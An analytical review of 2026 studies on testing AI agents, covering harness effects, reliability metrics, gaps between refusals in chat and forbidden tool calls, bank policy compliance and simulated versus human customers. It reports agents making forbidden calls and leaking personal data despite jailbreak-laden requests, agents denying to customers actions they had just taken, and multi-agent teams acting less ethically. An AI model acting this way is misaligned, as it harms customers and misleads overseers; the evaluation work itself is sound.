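Changing the harness doesn't always show why scores differ. On a benchmark of office work spread over several days, Kimi K2.7 in Codex CLI ended all 400 trials normally and scored 12 out of 100. In OpenCode it ended only 88% normally but scored 70. The researchers looked for trials in which the model's reasoning included a planned action but its response contained neither a tool call nor any text. They found this in 40.5% of trials in a third harness, Pi CLI, where Kimi also scored 12. The affected trials scored less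 than 1.3 points below the others in that harness, so fixing them would have left most of the gap in place.

### Harnesses that hide the model, and tests too small to tell

A harness can also make different models look the same. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark in which an agent must download trade records from an unreliable service. The original harness used ordinary code to retry failed requests, fetch every page, remove duplicates and submit the result. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

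The researchers then let the models make those decisions. In the original harness, seven models had submitted identical data on a task about duplicate records. After the change, four of them still got every record right in all five trials, GPT-4o averaged 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other two scored zero. A company might well prefer the original harness because it works with almost any model, but the scores from that harness don't help it choose between models.

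The same paper includes a small test on τ-bench that shows how a harness study can mislead. Three models attempted 15 tasks once in each of the benchmark's four built-in harnesses. Switching harnesses changed one model's success rate by up to 0.267. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and came last in another. The harness accounted for 2.9% of the variance in results and the model for 0.8%, so a careless reader could conclude that the harness matters more than three times as much as the model.

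A difference of 0.267 is four tasks out of 15. If every trial were a coin toss, the best and worst of four identical harnesses would differ by about 0.27 on average. As with Harness-Bench, the gap expected from chance is smaller than this because the harnesses share tasks, but testing three models also gave the study three chances to find a large gap. The variance shares are no more reliable. With four harnesses and three models, chance alone gives the harness one and a half times the model's share on average, because there are more harnesses to differ from one another. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues present the result only as an estimate. They report that none of their significance tests found a difference and that the noise from single trials is about as large as the spread.

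### Splitting a leaderboard's variance

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, 2026) ask how much a leaderboard's ranking would change if it were rerun with other harnesses and tasks. Their main data come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 harnesses in 29,923 trials and cost more than $47,000 to run. They count one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. Most combinations of model and harness are missing, and each benchmark has only two or three harnesses.

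Their method, generalizability theory, comes from research on educational and psychological tests, where the same difficulty arises when examiners of varying strictness mark different questions. It treats each trial's chance of success as a sum of separate contributions. For task t, model m and harness h,

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \mu + T_t + M_m + H_h + (TM)_{tm} + (TH)_{th} + (MH)_{mh}.$$

T is the easiness of the task, M the general strength of the model and H the general strength of the harness. The other terms are interactions. For example, (MH) is positive if the model does better in this harness than their general strengths would predict. The analysis estimates the variance of each term, written σ² with the matching subscript.

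A harness that helps every model equally doesn't alter their ranking, so H drops out of the comparison. The interactions do alter it. With n_t tasks and n_h harnesses, the reliability of the ranking of models is

$$R=\frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{TM}}{n_t}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{MH}}{n_h}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_t n_h}},$$

where σ²ₑ is the remaining luck of individual trials, about 3.3 on this scale. R is 1 if differences between models account for all the variation that affects the ranking, and 0 if they account for none of it.

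The term for the fit between model and harness is divided only by the number of harnesses, so adding tasks doesn't shrink it. If σ²_M, σ²_TM and σ²_MH all equal 1, fifty tasks in two harnesses give a reliability of 0.64, and infinitely many tasks would raise it only to 0.67. With the same 100 trials per model, twenty-five tasks in four harnesses give 0.76.

Hardy and colleagues found that, on the real leaderboard, unlimited extra tasks would add at most 0.10 to the reliability of any benchmark's ranking of models. Reliability ranged from 0.148, for the web-browsing test Online-Mind2Web, to 0.841. Unlimited tasks would raise Online-Mind2Web's reliability only to 0.153.

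They also estimated how closely results from two harnesses agree on the relative strength of the same models on the same tasks. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, the figure was 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) for Online-Mind2Web and 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947) for CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. The estimates are rough because there were so few harnesses, but the intervals don't overlap, so benchmarks do seem to differ in how much the harness matters.

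Low reliability can also mean that the models are nearly equal (σ²_M is small), as they are at the top of most leaderboards. Such models are hard to rank even with an excellent test.

For ranking models on agent work in general, spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raises the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks per benchmark would give roughly 0.71 for $8,144, a saving of 83%. The resulting model rankings also agreed better with four outside benchmarks than a simple average of scores did, but this comparison had as few as six models per benchmark, and every interval for the improvement included zero. A company that needs its agent for only one job gains little from testing on all nine benchmarks.

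Hardy and colleagues put an 84% probability on harnesses differing more than models do in which tasks they help to solve. The company should probably pay more attention to this result because, if it holds, a new harness can break requests that used to work without changing the average score. A company that updates its harness would need to rerun its old tasks and check each one.

### Standardise the harness, or test the pair

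There are two common responses to this. One is to run every model in the same harness, as the SEAL leaderboard does. The other is to treat the model and harness as one product.

A fixed harness is suited to comparing models because it removes the most obvious unfairness, that one developer may have put far more work into its harness than another. But the result holds only for that harness, which may suit some models better than others, as the reversal between DeepSeek and MiniMax shows. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore accept either a fixed harness or a grid of at least two models and two harnesses, and ask researchers to fully disclose the harness in every case. By the formula above, someone who wants to make a claim about models in general should spend money on more harnesses before more tasks.

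Testing a model and harness as a pair suits the question of what to deploy, and it gives much more reliable results. When Hardy and colleagues ranked fixed pairs instead of models, reliability rose to between 0.935 and 0.994, because the fit between model and harness became part of what the test measured. A published score for another pair is therefore a reason for the company to shortlist a model. It should then run the shortlisted models in its own harness, on its own tasks, and repeat the test when it changes the model or the harness.

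One objection is that the problem will fade as models improve and depend less on the software around them. Harness-Bench gives this some support: models with higher mean scores varied less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76 across the ten models). Part of that correlation comes from how the measure works, because a model that scores very badly in one or two harnesses gets both a low mean and a wide spread. Without Qwen, the clearest such case, the correlation is −0.67. Zhang, Xu and colleagues reply that developers have kept redesigning their harnesses as models improved, rather than discarding them. That is true, but it doesn't show that the choice of harness will matter as much for the next generation of models.

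### The same agent on the same task again

A model gives different results from one trial to the next even when its harness stays the same. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure agents on four dimensions of reliability borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What the testers do | How they compute the score |
|---|---|---|
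| Consistency | Run each task five times under the same conditions | Average of three parts: same outcome, similar actions, similar use of resources |
| Robustness | Reword the request; inject tool faults with a probability of 20%; change names and formats in the tools | Success rate after each change divided by the normal rate, capped at 1, then averaged |
| Predictability | Ask the agent after each task how confident it is that it succeeded | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result |
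| Safety | Have an AI judge look for broken constraints and grade their severity | 1 minus the share of trials with a violation times their average severity |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an agent that does serious harm in 1% of trials would still have an excellent average. If 10% of trials contain a violation and the average severity is 0.5, the safety score is 0.95. The researchers chose the severity weights (0.25, 0.5 and 1) themselves, and the safety score also depends on the AI judge being right.

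The outcome part of consistency is

$$C_{\text{out}}=1-\frac{4}{T}\sum_{t}s_t(1-s_t),$$

where s_t is the share of the trials of task t that succeeded and T is the number of tasks. The two imaginary agents that both average 75% get very different scores: 0.25 for the one that is equally erratic on every task, and 1 for the one that always solves the same three quarters of them. (Five trials per task flatter an erratic agent somewhat: one that succeeds half the time at random would score 0.2 on average, when its true consistency is zero.)

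The consistency score depends partly on capability, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. An agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent. Its consistency falls as it starts to solve some tasks some of the time, then has to rise again as its success rate nears 100%, because an average success rate of 90% guarantees a score of at least 0.64. This may partly explain why smaller models in the study were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest instead that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between trials, and both explanations could be true.

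They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with sound answer keys and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require browsing the web and reading files. Where the model allowed it, they turned off the randomness in its choice of words. The results still varied, which they attribute to causes such as rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers.

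Reliability did rise with capability over those two years, but only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. They were also uneven:

- Calibration improved clearly, meaning that newer agents' stated confidence matches their success rate better.
- Newer agents broke fewer constraints. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.
- Outcome consistency remained low in every model. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order.
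- Most agents coped well with failing tools, but many still did worse when the testers merely reworded the request.

The last result matters a good deal for customer service because customers phrase things differently, and a test with a single wording per task would miss it. The study used only one harness per benchmark, and the evidence above suggests that another harness might have given a different profile. The newest models it tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and developers have since released stronger ones.

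In *When Agents Fail*, GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI solved 69% of the 400 VitaBench tasks at least once in four trials, and its average success rate was 46.6%. These figures imply that it solved at most 39% of the tasks in all four trials (its pass^4), because each task it solved at all accounts for at least one of the successes. The true figure could be much lower. In all 76 combinations of model, harness and benchmark that the researchers compared, the success rate based on the best of four trials was higher than the average success rate.

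Similar averages can hide large differences between runs. In the trade-records benchmark, when the decisions were left to the models, GPT-5 averaged 0.930 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 0.924 over 50 trials each. Haiku never scored below 0.787, while GPT-5 sometimes scored zero.

An erratic result may also have a simple cause. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran GPT-4o 30 times on the task with duplicate records. It began by requesting page 0, although the pages start at 1. It solved the task in the 14 trials where it then varied the request and failed in the 16 where it didn't. A clearer error message might prevent most of the failures, but a developer who saw only a success rate of about half might attribute them to chance.

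### Models without a harness are inconsistent too

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, also found plenty of inconsistency in models that only answer questions, without tools or long tasks. Their benchmark has 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants.

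The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When models had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants to get credit for a prompt family, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Much of that drop comes simply from requiring several correct answers instead of one. If errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right 89% of the time.

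However, *Humanity's First Exam* reports that a single prompt causes most of the failures within a family, and that it is often the same prompt for models from different companies. Rerunning the model or switching to a competitor may therefore help little on those questions. Extra reasoning helped substantially on text and symbols but very little on images, and visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. The benchmark also uses prompts selected because a failure on them would be surprising, so its failure rates don't carry over to ordinary questions, let alone to a text conversation about an airline ticket.

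The exam does show that tests of models should be repeated, as tests of agents should. A tester can measure some of an agent's inconsistency with little effort by asking the bare model the same policy question in several wordings, such as whether an uninsured economy ticket is refundable. If the answers differ, the company has found a problem before building anything. It still has to run the agent itself repeatedly even if the answers agree.

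## Experiments that compare safe answers with safe actions

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and usually test this by reading the model's replies in chat. But an agent can also do harm through a tool call, whatever it writes to the user. A company therefore needs to know whether a model that refuses a request in chat would also refuse to carry it out. Experiments from 2026 suggest that it often wouldn't, although how often depends on the model, its instructions and what the researchers count as forbidden.

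### A refusal and a forbidden call in the same trial

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5) in six settings: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each setting had four or five simulated tools and records with invented personal details. In each setting, seven requests were for something the agent must not access and two were for permitted data. Most of the harmful requests included a jailbreak, wording designed to get round safety training.

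The researchers also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model. A neutral prompt described the agent's role. A safety prompt added that the agent should check authorisation before calling any tool, and a tool-encouraging prompt told it to call tools proactively. Further variations and repeats brought the total to 17,420 usable trials.

One program looked for forbidden calls and another looked for a refusal or personal details in the final message. Together they put each trial into one of four classes. These are the shares for two of the models on harmful requests with the tool-encouraging prompt:

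| Class | Forbidden call | Final message | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | Anything | 16% | 50% |
| Gap | Yes | Refuses, with no personal details | 28% | 1% |
| Leak | Yes | Contains personal details | 54% | 23% |
| Other unsafe | Yes | Neither | 2% | 26% |

Even with the safety prompt, 219 trials fell into the gap class, about 5% of those with harmful requests, and every model produced some.

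To measure how far a refusal can be trusted, Cartagena and Teixeira use a conditional probability:

$$P(\text{forbidden call}\mid\text{refusal in the final message}).$$

With the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 trials but also made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). Claude made one in 7.2% of its refusals. With the safety prompt, the rate ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek.

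A small gap doesn't mean that an agent is safe, since an agent that complied with every harmful request would have a gap of zero. DeepSeek made a forbidden call in half of its trials, but its gap in the table was only 1% because it rarely refused in words afterwards.

The share of trials without a forbidden call is a better measure of safety, but an agent can also score well on it by rarely using tools. With the neutral prompt, Claude was safe in 80% of trials and the other models in 21 to 33%. Claude made no tool call in 74% of trials, and Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of its lead to this. They point out that among trials with at least one call, each of the six models was safe in only 11 to 24%. That comparison seems unfair to Claude because it leaves out the trials with no call, and making no call is often the right response to a harmful request. A tester can distinguish caution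 from a general reluctance to use tools by checking how often the agent uses them for legitimate requests.

The order of events also makes the gap harder to interpret. The program scores the message that the agent writes after its last tool call, so the refusal always comes after the forbidden call. An agent that opened a record, saw that it was private and declined to pass it on would count as a gap. Cartagena and Teixeira reply that 76% of the 219 cases involved exactly one forbidden call, which they find hard to explain as exploration. But an agent that looked up one record and then refused would also make exactly one forbidden call. Their stronger reply is that the call is itself the violation. This is clearly right for a call that cancels a flight but more debatable for one that only reads a record.

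The results also depend on what counts as "forbidden". In four of the six settings, any call to a data-access tool counted, whatever its details. On legitimate requests, the program flagged 3.8% of trials overall and 14.2% of DeepSeek's. In one flagged trial, DeepSeek was asked to check a single setting and, after finding it, carelessly read the entire configuration. These errors are too rare to explain the main results.

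Some agents relied on protection that may not exist. In one trial, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the request was an attempt at manipulation, but still tried to read four production credentials because it expected the tools' access controls to determine whether the user had permission. The controls did block those calls, but the cancellation tool in τ-bench has no such control, and a company's tools may not either. Adding controls reduced leaks by 6 to 31 points with the neutral prompt, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before.

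### The same request with and without tools

*Mind the GAP* gave the agent tools in every trial, so it can't show what the same model would do in an ordinary chat. For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts in matched groups of three: a chat request, a similar request with tools available, and a version with tools and added pressure or jailbreak wording. Half the groups were harmful and half benign, and they covered finance, healthcare, education and law. A program checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or leaving out a required approval.

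Their main measure is the share of harmful requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call once the model had tools. The table compares it with the rate for requests that the model did not refuse in chat, which follows from the study's other figures:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat | Unsafe call under pressure, if refused in chat |
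|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% | 11% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% | 10% |

The largest gap, 66%, occurred in one model under pressure. Without pressure, the gaps ranged from 10 to 52%. A refusal in chat is still somewhat informative, since all five models made fewer unsafe calls on requests they had refused there, though the difference is small for Qwen. Command-R's figures are low partly because it seldom used tools. It called one on 11% of harmful requests, always unsafely, and on only 40% of benign ones.

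Unlike the chat prompts, the matched prompts name tools, so part of the gap could come from the wording. The study also doesn't measure how often a model that refused a chat request would have answered a reworded version.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) dealt with much of this problem by keeping each harmful request identical and changing only the instructions and tools around it. Instructions to behave like an agent, without any tools, changed the refusal rates of eight open-weight models by at most 8 percentage points. Showing a model the tools while still telling it to reply in ordinary language lowered refusal by 6 to 39 points. Telling it to use the tools brought the total drop to between 16 and 84 points. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of requests in chat, 55% when shown the tools and 10% when told to use them.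 The wording of the requests can't explain these drops, but the measurements aren't perfectly matched, because an AI judge assessed the chat replies while a program looked for the harmful function call in the versions with tools.

All of these tools were simulated, and a model might be less careful if its surroundings look artificial. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested this objection with a robot. Seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, received five requests to handle household objects in dangerous or disturbing ways. The models refused 73% of the requests in text but only 18 to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot, depending on the interface. Six of the models then controlled a real robot with the same cameras and commands, and they refused in 18% of 612 trials, compared with 19% in simulation. With a different control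 method, three models refused more often on the real robot (41%) than in simulation (31%).

Some of the robot's failures happened because the model didn't recognise the object it saw. But listing the objects in the prompt didn't help. For three of the hazards, models that had the list and wrote only a plan refused in 172 of 210 samples. When they had the same list and controlled the simulated robot, they never refused. The study has only five tasks with one wording each, and a robot arm is very different from a booking system. Still, the study makes it less likely that the gap is merely a product of simulation.

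### What the internal refusal signals explain

Gupta and colleagues also measured the strength of a refusal signal inside their five models. As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists separately for harmful and benign chat requests, and took the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". A new prompt's refusal signal is stronger the further its numbers lie along that direction.

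The signal was weaker with tools than in chat for four of the five models, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. In a random pair of one unsafe and one safe trial, the unsafe trial had the weaker signal 76 to 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

If a weak signal caused the unsafe calls, restoring it should prevent them, so the researchers reset the signal to its strength in the matching chat prompt. This removed 24% of Qwen's unsafe calls, 13% of Llama's and 90% of Gemma's, though Gemma had made few. In most of these cases the model stopped calling a tool. Of the calls the models still made, 80 to 96% were unsafe. In Mistral and Llama, strengthening the signal further until nearly all unsafe calls disappeared also removed 87 to 90% of the calls for benign requests.

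The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model acts much more than whether its action is safe. It may not represent refusal in every model, because removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more chat requests. Rodríguez and colleagues found that models with tools still represent a request's harmfulness internally, but refuse only at a higher level of harmfulness than they do without tools. This suggests that the problem is mainly in acting on the information, not in detecting it.

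### Whether refusal training carries over

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested whether refusal in text and restraint with tools are entirely separate, in which case training one would not affect the other. They gave seven small open-weight models a tool that fetches a web page. They paired 296 harmful requests with relevant pages, and also asked each model to summarise the same pages. The models called the tool for 95 to 100% of the summaries and for 8 to 90% of the harmful requests, so inability to use the tool can't explain the lower rates.

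The model wrote a refusal in the same turn as 33.6% of the harmful calls. It had not yet seen the page, so it can't have been responding to the page's contents. It often went on to give a harmful final answer despite the refusal. In Mistral-Nemo-12B, 47% of the harmful calls came with a refusal and 87% led to a harmful final answer, so at least a third of the calls must have had both.

The researchers then trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests with helpful answers. The training data contained no tool calls. Harmful calls fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, by 54.8 in Hermes-3 and by 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B, while all three still called the tool for 95 to 99% of the benign requests. This is good evidence that refusal training in text can sometimes carry over to tool calls, although the trained models still called the tool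 for roughly 28 to 51% of harmful requests.

The results for the other four models were inconclusive. Two stopped using the tool for benign requests, one used it less, and one produced repeated fragments of tool calls. The researchers trained each model only once with a single recipe, and they describe the experiment as a pilot.

A test of an agent still has to examine what the agent writes, because counting tool calls alone would also have been misleading. Mistral-7B called the tool for only 8% of harmful requests, but it gave harmful answers from its own knowledge in 64.5% of the trials where it made no call.

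Other remedies are possible. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that models that process images also refuse less when they use tools, and that repeating the original request and image before the final response restored some of the lost refusals. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes training on actions, in which an agent practises carrying out benign requests, refusing malicious ones and asking the user to confirm sensitive steps.

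### How the harness affects rule-following

Most customers aren't trying to cause harm, so a company will more often worry about ordinary rules, such as when a refund is allowed. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, put four open-weight models in a simulated bank with a 40-section manual. About half of the sections bear on the test cases, and most of their rules paraphrase EU law. The rest are realistic filler, such as opening hours. Each model handled 156 cases in each of five harnesses. One harness, a fixed pipeline, looks up the facts in advance and asks the model for a list of actions and a message. Another, the tool loop, lets the model choose its own steps. The other three each make one change to the tool loop: the agent has to search for the policy, its instructions include a long customer history, or a second copy of the model reviews every action and message before it goes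 out.

A program scored the executed actions and messages. To count as correct, the agent had to avoid everything forbidden and also do everything required.

| Model | Fixed pipeline | Tool loop | Policy by search | Long history | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
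| Gemma 4 31B | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |
| All models | 90.5% | 88.8% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 92.1% |

The harnesses' average scores across the models differed by less than 5 points, but Qwen's score ranged from 82.1% to 93.6%, and it ranked last with policy search and first with a reviewer. The evidence that harnesses affect models differently is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07). *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found a similar pattern on question-based safety tests. Two common kinds of harness changed the average score by less than 2 points. With a third, which splits up the input and combines the results, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear, and Llama 4 gained 18.8.

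The reviewer reduced violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases without causing more wrongful refusals. It didn't help with the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan, where agents scored 67% with or without it. Huyut suggests that the reviewer makes the same mistake with dates as the agent. Ordinary code that counts the days would be a more sensible safeguard.

In 26% of the 287 violations, the agent denied to the customer that it had taken the action it had just taken. Typically, it processed a late withdrawal and then said that the deadline had passed. An AI judge that saw only the conversation would probably pass such a trial. Two AI judges identified these denials and agreed well with a human check of 100 cases. But the customer's second message was scripted and often assumed that the agent had refused, which may have encouraged the denials.

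The pipeline shows how a model can issue a call and then refuse without any intent to deceive. Denials accompanied 41% of the pipeline's violations. The model wrote its list of actions before its message, and in several cases it corrected its date calculation halfway through the message. By then the withdrawal was already on the list, and the harness carried it out.

In this study, a violation is a breach of the manual, which can be stricter than the law. For example, EU law requires a warning when a complex investment is inappropriate for a customer, but the manual requires a refusal. This matters less for a company testing its own agent, because the company wants the agent to follow company policy.

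### From one agent to a team

Some harnesses divide the work among several agents that run on the same model. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 business tasks. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on business goals but worse on ethics. Single agents refused more often, but about 78% of the ethics gap on the consulting tasks remained after the researchers removed the refusals. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also found the teams' work less ethical. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared on most tasks, and the researchers found no general gap for the two GPT models they tested.

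In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause using five Claude models. In one task, a manager agent and eight coding agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap, 3 points. A small gap on one task is therefore weak evidence that the gap will be small on another.

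The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program and discovered its harmful errors less often, and were less likely to try to fix those they found. Single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. However, the AI annotator that identified the behaviours could see each program's final score, which may have influenced its labels. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

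Changing who was responsible gives more direct evidence. In some teams, the manager named one coding agent as safety lead, made it responsible for the whole program and let it edit any part. This raised the sepsis score by 26 points over the ordinary team, though the benefit was uneven for two models. Adding a written safety specification raised it by 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable.

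The two goals conflicted, so the researchers needed a standard for balancing them, and they used the single agent's balance. A hospital might prefer a different balance, but it would want to choose that itself rather than have it change because the developer split the work among nine agents.

Reviews between agents didn't reliably help these teams, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Huyut's result may differ because the bank's reviewer had an easier job. It could check one proposed action against a written rule and block it, whereas the sepsis program's failures might appear only after all eight parts were combined.

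## Experiments that replace simulated users with people

Most tests of conversational agents use a second model to simulate the customer, because recruiting people is slow and expensive. If that model doesn't behave as customers do, the agent's score may not predict how well it serves real customers, even when the state check is perfect. Two 2026 studies examined this on τ-bench by having people play the customer.

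### How the simulated customer affects the score

The simulator's instructions in the original τ-bench often give the customer a mood or personality as well as a task. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) removed these but left the tasks unchanged. GPT-4.1, acting as the agent, then succeeded on more retail tasks with all six simulator models, and its average success rate rose from 61% to 68%. Its average on airline tasks barely changed. The simulator models also interpreted the same mood differently. When told that the customer was "extremely distraught", Llama 3 wrote stage directions for sobbing, while GPT-4o said only that it was really upset.

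Test results can also depend on what the simulator volunteers. In an example from *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026), a shopping agent asked for an order number. One simulator gave only the number, and the agent wrongly concluded that it couldn't find the order. A second simulator had offered further account details without being asked, and the agent completed the return. A test that used only the second simulator would have missed the fault.

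*MIMESIS* (2026) reports that Claude Opus refused to simulate the user in a persuasion game, so every agent scored zero regardless of its ability.

### Eighteen retail tasks in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation* (January 2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues first changed only the simulator, keeping GPT-4o as the agent. Averaged over three runs, the agent's success rate on the 115 retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The widest gap is about three standard errors, so it is probably not just luck, although picking the largest of six possible comparisons makes a chance result more likely.

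They then recruited people for 18 of the tasks. To vary the difficulty, they ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o playing both the agent and the customer, then chose three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. Participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each received four tasks and chatted with the same GPT-4o agent. The researchers removed names and personality cues from the scripts and told participants to complete every request, invent nothing and otherwise behave naturally.

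The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with US participants. On the same 18 tasks, its success rate with simulated users was 50.0%, which is 4.8 points higher. The 67.8% above is not comparable because it covers all 115 tasks.

An average can hide errors that cancel out, so Seshadri and colleagues also calculated a calibration error:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_i w_i\,\bigl|s_i^{\text{human}}-s_i^{\text{sim}}\bigr|,$$

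where the two s terms are the success rates with people and with the simulator at difficulty level i, and w is the share of human conversations at that level. Suppose there are two levels with equally many conversations. With the simulator, the agent succeeds on 20% of the hard tasks and 80% of the easy ones. With people, it succeeds on 40% and 60%. Both averages are 50%, but the calibration error is 20 points.

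The figure for US participants was 15.1 points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. The researchers conclude that simulation underestimates the agent's performance on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderately difficult ones.

### How much of the error is luck

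Five runs give only a rough estimate of a task's difficulty. An agent that fails a task five times in a row may still have a true success rate of 10 or 20% on it, so it would sometimes succeed in new conversations, whoever played the customer. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which a group chosen for its extreme results tends to look less extreme when measured again.

If people and the simulator were equivalent, and the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a task with k successes in five runs would have an expected success rate of (k + 1)/7 in new conversations. That is 14% for tasks that always failed and 57% for those that succeeded three times. Regression to the mean could therefore explain nearly half of the rise from 0 to 30.8% on the hardest tasks, but very little of the fall from 60 to 39.0% on the moderate ones. However, there are only three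 tasks at each level, and each observed rate is only about two standard deviations from the expected one.

The calibration error adds up absolute differences, so chance differences at one level can't cancel those at another. Under the same assumptions, even a perfect simulator would have an error of about 11 points, or about 9 if more of the tasks were very easy or very hard. Much of the 15.1-point error could therefore be an artefact of the design.

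In a follow-up, the researchers told the simulator to be less polite, reran the 18 tasks, and found that 11 changed difficulty level. They take this as a sign that difficulty is sensitive to the prompt. But under the assumptions above, rerunning the simulator unchanged would also change the difficulty level of 10 or 11 tasks. They could have avoided the problem by using one set of simulated runs to label difficulty and another to measure the simulated success rate.

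### Dialect and age

The differences between groups of people are more reliable because every group had the same tasks and the same agent. Seshadri and colleagues compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), based on self-reported race and dialect.

| Participants | Age | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
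|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| | 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| | 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with Standard American English speakers and 39.4% with AAVE speakers. The gap remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among the oldest participants, but only 22 of them were AAVE speakers. The differences between countries were not significant.

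The simulator was also least accurate for AAVE speakers. Its overall calibration error for them was 20.3 points, well above what chance would produce with a perfect simulator. For Standard American English speakers the error was 11.7 points, which is close to the chance level. A company that tested only with this simulator would have had no warning that the agent served some customers much worse.

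The study doesn't show what caused the gap. The agent called the right tool with wrong details more often for AAVE speakers (in 39.0% of tasks, against 25.2%), which could mean it misunderstood them. But race and dialect coincide completely in this sample, and the groups may also have read the scripts differently.

### 451 people and 31 simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covered all 165 retail and airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States, in three separate batches, so that three different people attempted each task. They also ran 31 simulators on the same tasks and combined six comparisons between the simulators and people into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100.

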